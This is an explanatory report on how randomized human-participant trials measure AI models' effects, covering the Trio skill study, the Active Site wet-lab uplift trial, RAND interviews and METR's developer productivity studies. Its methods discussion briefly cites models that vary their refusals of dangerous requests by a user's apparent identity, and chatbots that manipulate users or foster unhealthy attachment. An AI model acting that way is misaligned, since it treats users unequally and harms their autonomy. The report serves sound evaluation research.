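# Can Human-Participant Studies Keep Pace with Frequently Updated AI Models?

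## What is human-participant evaluation, and why is it used on AI?

Human-participant evaluation tests an AI system by having people use it, or respond to what it produces, and measuring the effect on them. Researchers might measure whether the system changes how fast a programmer works, what a patient decides to do about a symptom, how firmly a voter holds an opinion, or whether a beginner can carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. The systems tested are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which respond to text with text or computer code.

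Most tests of these models have no such participants. A developer runs the model on a set list of questions, scores the answers and publishes the scores at release. When people are involved, they usually judge the model's answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google, which asked specialists to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nobody tried to use the answers, so the exercise did not show how much further an attacker could get with Gemini than without it.

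### What a test can measure

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) describe three layers of testing: capability (what a model produces), human interaction (what a person achieves with it) and systemic impact (what happens to many people over time). In their example of misinformation, a capability test measures how often a system produces false statements. Whether readers believe those statements depends on who the readers are, where they see them and whether the application labels AI-generated content, so measuring belief requires a test with readers. Damage to public trust in shared media also depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions, which an experiment on individual readers will not capture. In the authors' collection of the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023, most tested capability, and few tested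 human interaction or systemic impact.

### One trial, step by step

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. It is usually a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to a treatment or comparison condition. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, point out that "uplift" is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. Performance fell in the trial described next.

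In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether programmers who rely on an AI assistant still learn the tools they are using. They recruited 52 software engineers. According to Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works, they were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

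Shen and Tamkin then randomly assigned the engineers to an AI group, which had the assistant, or a control group, meaning the participants who work without the AI system under test. They compared the groups on experience, use of Python and a few other points to check that they were similar. The AI group had 15 people with seven or more years of coding experience, and the control group had 14. Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI and then had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks in Trio. The AI group had a chat window beside their code running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Afterwards, both groups took the same 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. Shen and Tamkin had registered the marking rubric before the experiment began, so they could not adjust it to suit the answers.

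The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, so access to the assistant lowered scores by about 17 percentage points. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but a gap that large would occur by chance roughly four times in ten.

Where scoring takes judgement, assessors should not know which group a piece of work came from, because an assessor who expects AI to help a group may mark its work generously. The control group should have whatever resources people would use anyway. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of novices in a laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had assessors judge each task blind and gave the control group the internet but no language models. Vaccaro and colleagues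 would also run the AI system alone on the same tasks, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work. In the Trio experiment, the assistant could write the full solution to both tasks on request, so the finished code would have been a poor measure of what anyone had learned.

### The average effect

For each person, let Y(with AI) be the score that person would get with the system, and Y(without AI) the score the same person would get without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of the difference across everyone in the group of interest:

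average effect = mean of [Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)]

No researcher can observe the same person both with and without the AI system. An engineer who has just learned Trio with an assistant cannot go back and learn it for the first time without one, so every participant is missing one of the two scores. Random assignment solves this problem for groups, though not for individuals. Because chance alone decides who has the AI system, the average score in the AI group estimates what all participants would have scored with it, and the average in the control group estimates what they would all have scored without it. The difference between the two averages estimates the average effect.

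Four invented engineers make this concrete.

| Engineer | Y(with AI) | Y(without AI) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 65 | −25 |
| C | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| D | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Mean | 55 | 70 | −15 |

If random assignment gives the assistant to A and C, the researcher sees scores of 50 and 70 with AI and 65 and 80 without, and estimates an effect of −12.5. If A and B get it, the estimate is −27.5. The estimates from all six possible draws average exactly −15, and with more people, a single estimate tends to be closer to the true average effect. Engineer C does better with the assistant, but the average doesn't show this, and a trial of this design could not identify C as someone who benefits.

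Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, which is about 0.75 for the Trio quiz. They have in mind dangerous tasks that a novice may be unable to do unaided. If performance without AI is zero, any success with AI makes the ratio infinite, which they treat as a warning that the system has made a harmless person capable of harm. The drawback is that the ratio is unstable when few people succeed, since two successes with AI against one without it counts as a doubling.

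### Tests that need no new participants

Automated evaluation is any test of a model that needs no new human participants. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers can rerun on each new model. Because the questions stay the same, different models' scores are easy to compare.

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving medical advice, have no single right answer. A model grader is a language model that scores the outputs of such tasks in place of a human rater.

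A simulated user is a language model that plays the person in a conversation with the model being tested. It lets researchers run tests over many turns, and it can take the place of people they would hesitate to expose to harm.

A population simulation uses many simulated people, often interacting with one another, to estimate effects on a society or a large group. Researchers might use one to study systemic impact, such as how opinion shifts when a whole town consults the same chatbot.

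### Three kinds of validity

A trial can have problems with its measures, its comparison or how far its results generalize. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) illustrate each kind of problem with cases from AI research.

A study has construct validity if its measures and conditions represent what it is meant to study. For example, a trial of writing quality lacks construct validity if it only counts words.

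A study has internal validity if the AI system caused the difference that the study found. If members of the control group hear about the assistant from colleagues and quietly start using it, the gap between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the assistant's effect.

External validity is whether a study's result holds for other people, settings, times and models. A finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next, which may be more capable or behave differently.

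Intervention fidelity refers to whether participants received the AI system reported in the study. A provider can compromise it by updating a model during a trial without telling anyone. Researchers can guard against this by using a model snapshot, a frozen version that the provider keeps available under a fixed identifier. Paskov and colleagues count a loss of fidelity as a threat to both construct and internal validity.

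### Why safety researchers want human evidence

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a general case for interactive evaluation, which follows an exchange over many turns or measures its effect on the user over time, rather than testing isolated inputs and outputs as static tests do. They are concerned about harms such as manipulation, overreliance and unhealthy attachment to a companion chatbot, which can build up over weeks even when each reply would pass a safety check.

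Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in static tests. First, the tests examine one reply at a time, so they miss patterns that cause harm only through repetition and behaviour that appears late in a conversation. For instance, models' expressions of selfhood or emotion appear disproportionately after the first reply. Second, static tests treat all users as alike, although models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests with the user's apparent identity, and responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Third, static tests measure output instead of impact. Software can flag a reply as manipulative, but the reply alone doesn't show whether it changed the reader's decision.

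Some of these objections count against automated testing more than others. Longer conversations and more varied simulated users would partly answer the complaints about single replies and the universal user, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept this by counting an automated test with a realistic, adaptive simulated user as interactive. The complaint about impact is harder to answer, because researchers have to measure effects on people at least once. Ibrahim and colleagues allow that an inexpensive static test for a model behaviour can serve as a proxy once human experiments have linked that behaviour to an effect on users. This is a large concession, and its value depends on how long that link holds as models change.

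The argument is more direct for deliberate misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues note that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and that Anthropic has made a similar pledge. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novice could have done otherwise, which is Y(without AI). Benchmarks don't measure this. Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, usually doesn't either. The exercise ends when the harmful text appears, and reports rarely compare that text with what a motivated person could do with a search engine.

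Researchers running human trials cannot ethically have volunteers build a weapon, so they substitute safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that performance on these substitutes does not always predict performance on the actual task.

### The 2026 guidelines and the problem of time

Kelly and colleagues wrote their guidelines because the field had almost no agreed standards. They set out 33 guidelines for running an "AI evaluation RCT", their name for a randomized trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. The guidelines are organized around five principles: the three kinds of validity, sound statistics, and enough openness for others to check the work. They recommend that researchers register the protocol in advance, measure skill and familiarity with AI before randomizing, give both groups the same interface apart from the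 AI, log who actually used it, and keep graders blind. They also recommend recording the exact model version and prompts.

In the guidelines, Kelly and colleagues also call for p below 0.005 for new causal claims, where most fields accept 0.05. The Trio result, at 0.010, does not meet that standard. Vaccaro and colleagues consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they keep the threshold at 0.05 and ask for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

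A trial needs more participants if it uses a stricter significance threshold or aims for a higher chance of detecting a real effect. For a moderate effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the upper end of what Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for, a two-group trial needs about 100 people per group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 raises that to about 165 per group, as does keeping the threshold at 0.05 and raising the chance of detection to 95%.

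Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and they concede that AI systems change faster than such experiments can run. A laboratory can rerun a benchmark overnight on a model released that morning, but a human study of the same model needs new participants, because the previous ones have already learned the task. It usually also needs a new control group, because what people can do without the system changes too. Vaccaro and colleagues describe frontier models as advancing from week to week, while a large human study can take months to plan, run and analyse.

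## How long does a human study take, and how many models appear meanwhile?

Researchers have to design a human study, get ethics approval, recruit participants, run the study, analyze the results and publish them. How long this takes depends mainly on what the participants have to do.

Suppose researchers want to know whether ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's opinion of a tax. People can take part from home, and recruitment websites can supply hundreds of paid participants in a day or two. Software assigns them to groups and records their answers. Data collection ends within days, so most of the study's time goes to design, ethics review and writing.

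Laboratory and workplace studies are slower at almost every stage. A laboratory has a limited number of benches, and volunteers have to travel there and complete safety training before they start. In a workplace, researchers also have to wait for participants to finish their work. Testing whether an assistant shortens projects that normally last a month takes several weeks, even with more participants.

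### The Active Site trial

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues is a well-documented case of a slow study. They ran it at Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The trial tested whether language models help novices with the kinds of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Nobody knew whether AI models would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, and benchmark results had made the question pressing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher among the trial's senior authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

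Earlier hands-on studies had mostly been short or had ten participants at most, so the team had little to copy. They had to invent tasks that were safe but representative, pilot them and decide what would count as success. An institutional review board, which approves research on people, had to pass the protocol, and a second committee reviewed its biological safety. Changes also needed approval. On the second day, so few participants were passing the warm-up task that the researchers amended the protocol to let people move on with a lower score.

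The team advertised for volunteers around Boston at universities, at community events and on social media. Volunteers could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and they had to be free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks. The team aimed for 160 people and enrolled 153, of whom 81% were undergraduates. METR reports that four people were dedicated to the project for over a year.

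The 39 sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and totalled 156 hours per person. Participants came in morning and afternoon shifts so that there would be enough workstations.

All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Both groups could search the internet, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group.

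Participants worked alone on five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, and the last was measuring a quantity of RNA. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, because building a virus requires all of them.

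### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helped, and found no evidence that it did (P = 0.759).

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (P = 0.059). The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%), and the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials.

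Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the interval includes the possibility that AI made no difference or even reduced success. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This evidence makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the benefit was modest or absent.

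The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates that occurred. The researchers had planned for about 19% success without AI and 40% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Others had also expected more people to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a total of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. Their median forecasts were that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer trials, and either would add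 to the delay.

### Models released before the results

METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. While it ran, Hong and colleagues gave the AI group two new models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They published their results as a preprint, a paper posted before journal review, on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The sessions had taken about a third of that time.

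The table below compares the trial's dates with those of the flagship releases in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A flagship here is a general-purpose model that its developer launched as its new leading model.

| Date | Event | Days since first session |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | First session | 0 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, and the AI group gets access | 42 |
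| 18 August 2025 | The AI group gets access to Claude Opus 4.1 | 53 |
| 22 August 2025 | Last session | 57 |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 |
| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | 140 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 151 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 168 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 224 |
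| 18 February 2026 | Preprint | 237 |

Two developers released five flagships between the last session and the preprint. A looser definition of flagship would add GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI launched the same day as Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model Anthropic launched the day before the preprint. Google, which is not in the table, released Gemini 3 Pro in the same period.

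Four of the models in the trial were also unavailable in the ordinary chatbot apps by the day the preprint appeared. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from Claude's menu on 16 January 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), although developers could still use them.

### Counting the releases missed

A simple ratio makes it possible to compare studies:

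releases missed = total delay ÷ release interval

The total delay runs from the day researchers settle on the models to the day they publish. The release interval is the average time between new models.

OpenAI released seven flagship models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on average 65 days apart. Anthropic also released seven, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, on average 56 days apart. Together, the two companies released a flagship about every 30 days. At that rate, about eight would appear during a delay of 237 days. The table lists seven, including the two that the AI group received during the trial. Between one and two would appear during an online study that takes six weeks from choosing a model to posting the results.

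How far a study lags behind new models depends partly on when it commits to specific versions. Active Site's preparation took many months, but the team had specified the models by developer and let the AI group use whatever was current, so the preparation didn't make the models older. If the ethics approval or the study's software had been tied to one version, the lag would have started much earlier. Adding new models during the trial helped less, because the AI group had Opus 4.1 for only the last five of the 39 sessions. The results therefore mostly describe the models of June 2025.

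Even a much faster laboratory trial would finish too late to inform the decision to release the model it tested. METR says the time between the end of a model's training and its planned deployment is usually days or a few weeks, so it proposes regular trials alongside the release process, perhaps two a year.

### The rhythm in autumn 2026

OpenAI released flagship models about as often in autumn 2026 as in the year before, but it was releasing more models in between. The Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's collection of the company's announcements. Between the two, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and, on 26 October, GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic launched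 Fable 5.1 on 1 September and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by late November.

If researchers started a trial on 1 September 2026 and kept to Active Site's schedule, they would publish in late April 2027. At the past year's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about eight flagship models in that time.

The number of releases is only a rough measure of how outdated a result is, because some releases bring much larger changes than others, and the size of the change varies by task. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the new model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid remote work, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, is smaller, from 65.6% to 74.2%.

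### Why small effects take longer to measure

The smaller the effect, the more people a study needs, and finding them and putting them through the study takes time. When each participant either succeeds or fails, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the success rate with it. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary from person to person. The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)². Both values come from the normal distribution, where 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

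To tell a success rate of 50% from one of 60%, researchers need 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. To tell 50% from 55%, they need about 1,560. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

How much this lengthens a study depends on how quickly people can go through it. If an online panel supplied 500 participants a day, collecting the data would take about two days for the larger effect and six for the smaller one. A laboratory that handles 153 people every eight weeks, as Active Site's did, would need about 40 weeks for the larger effect and more than three years for the smaller one. At one flagship release every 30 days, about nine models would appear in the first case and 38 in the second. A bigger laboratory would shorten the wait, but it would cost more and need more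 staff.

Studies also need more participants when success is rare. If AI had doubled the 6.6% success rate in Active Site's control group, researchers would have needed about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The effect may be smaller than that. After seeing the results, the people Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median forecast of 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. If 5% succeeded without AI, detecting that difference would require about 2,200 people per group.

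### What a trial costs beside a benchmark

According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Building a good biology benchmark can cost a similar amount. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outperformed the virologists, cost $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, cost $2.9 million.

Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, while a single trial cost $1.9 million. METR argues that the costs over a year are closer than they look, because benchmarks also need replacing. A biology benchmark is most useful for safety while models score below experts, since a low score is then a reason to think the model is not yet dangerous. Models now outscore experts on most of these benchmarks within months, and developers then need a harder one. METR's argument is fair as far as cost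 is concerned, but it doesn't apply to speed.

METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed. Designing and piloting the tasks, getting approval, equipping the laboratory and recruiting participants cost about the same however many models the participants use. Once the participants are there, METR says, giving them one more model is straightforward.

That holds if the new model is added to those participants can already choose from, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were. But participants in the AI group could switch between models at any time, so researchers can't separate GPT-5's effect from that of the other models. To measure one model separately, they would have to give it its own group. Under the trial's original plan, that means about 75 more people and 11,700 more laboratory hours, although models tested at the same time could share a control group.

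To test a model released after the last session, researchers have to recruit participants again. The tasks, the software and the team's experience carry over, so METR expects later trials to take less time. It considers a lack of skilled staff, especially people who can manage daily operations, a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

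## What goes wrong when the model, the users and the control group change?

While a study is running, the provider may update the model, participants may become more skilled with AI, and people in the control group may start using it too. Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research organisation RAND, asked 16 researchers about these problems in July and August 2025. Each had run a human uplift study of a language model or was running one.

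The interviews covered 16 studies with between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, and a median of 110. Six were about biology, and others were about programming, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. Three will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons. A study of the median size, split equally, has 55 people in each group, little more than half of what a trial usually needs to detect a moderate effect. Many of these studies therefore had little precision to lose.

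Paskov and colleagues sorted what they heard into nine problems. For each one, they judged whether it was familiar from trials in other fields and whether the usual remedies still work.

| Problem | Validity at risk | Familiar from other trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the ways to reach a goal | Construct | Yes |
| It is unclear what the control group should be allowed to use | Construct | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
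| The people of interest, such as attackers, are hard or impossible to recruit | External | Yes |
| Skill with AI varies between people and grows over time | Internal, external | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
| The model changes during the study (intervention fidelity) | Construct, internal | No |
| AI use, or what people learn from it, spreads to the control group | Internal | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
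| Participants know they have AI, and their expectations affect the result | Internal, external | Yes, but the usual remedies fall short |
| Secrecy keeps methods out of published reports | External | Yes |
| Readers apply a result to other models and later dates | External | Yes |

These ratings are the team's own judgement, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company. The team had good reason to single out intervention fidelity, though, because a provider can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a drug's formula stays the same throughout a clinical trial.

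### Updates during a study

One interviewee was planning a cybersecurity study with a public model that could run code and install software tools. The model then began refusing more requests under the same name, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee said that an unnoticed update like this in a three-month study means "comparing apples and oranges."

How much a model update harms a trial depends on who receives it. Suppose a 12-week trial tests the same number of people each week. For the first five weeks, the AI group has a model that raises scores by 4 points. The provider then replaces it for everyone with one that raises them by 16 points, which stays in place for the remaining seven weeks.

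average effect = (5 × 4 + 7 × 16) ÷ 12 = 132 ÷ 12 = 11 points

The trial keeps its internal validity because AI access was still assigned at random and everyone in the AI group got the new model on the same day. AI access raised scores by an average of 11 points over those 12 weeks. But neither model alone had an 11-point effect, so the trial loses construct validity if the researchers report that figure as the effect of one model. The figure also depends on when the provider updates the model. With the same two models, the average effect would have been 13 points if the update had come after three weeks and 8 points if it had come after eight.

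Researchers who know the date of the update can estimate the two effects separately, but less precisely. If each group has 55 people, spread evenly over the 12 weeks, about 23 per group took part before the update and 32 after. Researchers can also define the treatment as access to whatever models are current, as in Active Site's laboratory trial. The 11-point estimate would then be correct, but of little use to anyone deciding whether the newer model is safe.

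An update that reaches only some participants damages internal validity. Suppose a trial has two AI groups, and only one receives training in how to write prompts. If the provider happens to update the trained group's accounts first, that group will score 12 points higher even if the training is worthless. The researchers would credit the training with an effect of the update. Where the provider offers a fixed snapshot of the model, using it would prevent both problems.

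### Users who improve

A result can go out of date even if nobody releases a new model, because users get better at using the existing one. The interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use one. A trial of today's beginners can therefore lack external validity, because it underestimates how much a model will help people next year. If one group happens to contain more practised users than the other, this also weakens internal validity, because the difference in skill gets mixed up with the model's effect.

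Another interviewee distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they would do if a developer launched the model and they had a few years to practice using it. People often confuse the two. A trial measures current performance, but safety decisions usually depend on performance after those years of practice.

### Control groups that use AI

People in the control group of an AI trial may have a chatbot on their phone, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. If an assistant raises scores by 12 points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits as much, the control group's average rises by 3 points and the measured effect falls to 9. AI can also affect people who never use it, for instance when classmates share what they learned from a chatbot.

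The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, scheduling the groups at different times, and letting people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty. Paskov and colleagues note that rewards for good performance make participants try as hard as they would in real life, but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Even control participants who follow instructions not to use AI still use some technology. Programmers had software that completed lines of code before they had AI assistants, and search engines now often include AI. The tools that count as "without AI" therefore change from year to year.

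The baseline that studies compare against also changes. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. Suppose researchers run a trial every year, comparing the newest model with the tools people already have, and find a gain of 5 points three years in a row. Each gain looks modest, but people may now perform 15 points better than they did before the first trial. If researchers kept the original control conditions, they would measure the full 15 points, but they would overstate what the newest model adds, since most of the gain was already available without it.

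### METR's first developer study

METR ran into several of these problems when it tried to measure whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. For its first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

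Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they could use search engines but not generative AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each of 246 tasks.

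Because METR randomized tasks instead of people, each developer served as their own comparison. This removes much of the noise from some developers being faster than others, so a study needs fewer people. It also means everyone has to do about half their tasks without AI.

The researchers measured the change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

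The estimated change in completion time with AI was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so a task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

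Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that later models might well speed up developers in the same setting. One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, was struck by how much more capable the models had become since February 2025, when the participant took part. The same participant could not remember whether they had used agents (AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) at the start.

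### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 to find out whether the effect had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The study had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, who contributed over 800 tasks. METR again randomized the tasks, but this time it paid developers $50 an hour.

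| Study | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second study's estimates alone do not establish that AI saved time. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low.

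The main reason is that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread during 2025, and more developers said they were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so the study missed many of the people who expected the most from AI. Participants could also choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% told METR that they withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

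The lower pay probably made this worse, although METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. The two studies are also harder to compare because pay changed along with the models.

Withholding tasks distorts the result. Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of every 100 tasks and by 50% on the other 40.

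true average saving = (60 × 10% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 26%

Now suppose the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps most, leaving 80 in the study.

measured saving = (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%) ÷ 80 = 20%

A better model can make the measured saving fall. Suppose the next model cuts the time needed for those 40 tasks by 80%, and the developer now refuses to do any of them by hand. The true average saving across all 100 tasks rises to 38%, but the study can include only the other 60, where the saving is 10%.

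Randomization can't correct for tasks that developers withheld before the coin flip. The comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but they no longer represent the developers' work, which weakens external validity. Internal validity was also at risk, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time measured without AI will be too short, and the study will underestimate how much time AI saves.

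Measuring time had also become harder. A developer might do something unrelated while an agent worked on a task, and some told METR that they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to estimate how much selection mattered. The average time saving was an estimated 6%, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the cases in the data where AI helped most, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, but the calculation still relies on tasks that developers were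 willing to submit, so it can't account for a withheld task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, a saving of 90%.

Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It regards the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more.

### Old tasks and new tasks

Even if developers had submitted every task, the result would depend on which tasks counted as their work, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time per piece of code but doesn't change the time per document, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code.

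The engineer's old workload used to take eight hours and now takes six, a 33% speedup. The new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a 50% speedup. Under some simplifying assumptions, the value of the engineer's work has increased by between 33% and 50%.

The gap widens when AI saves more time. If a piece of code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, METR's figures become 67% for the old tasks and 200% for the new ones, while the value of the work rises by 124%. METR's developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, but they already knew what AI could do. Their lists probably fell between the old workload and the new one, so the measured time saving is hard to translate into extra value.

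### METR's alternatives

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Three of them could keep a group that works without AI:

- **Shorter, more intensive experiments**, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI.
- **Fixed tasks**, which METR sets itself, so that developers can't withhold the ones where AI helps most. Such tasks may be less realistic, since the developers in the first study worked on projects they knew well.
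- **Randomizing developers**, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This reduces the selection of tasks, but even more people may refuse to join, and the study has less power to detect an effect.

The other three were observational data on how people use AI, questionnaires, and automated evaluations of what agents can do alone. METR has since published work of all three kinds.

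METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They typically said that AI had made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR had reason to doubt these answers, since developers in its first trial had believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also warns that trials may become more expensive because working without AI takes increasingly long compared with working with it.

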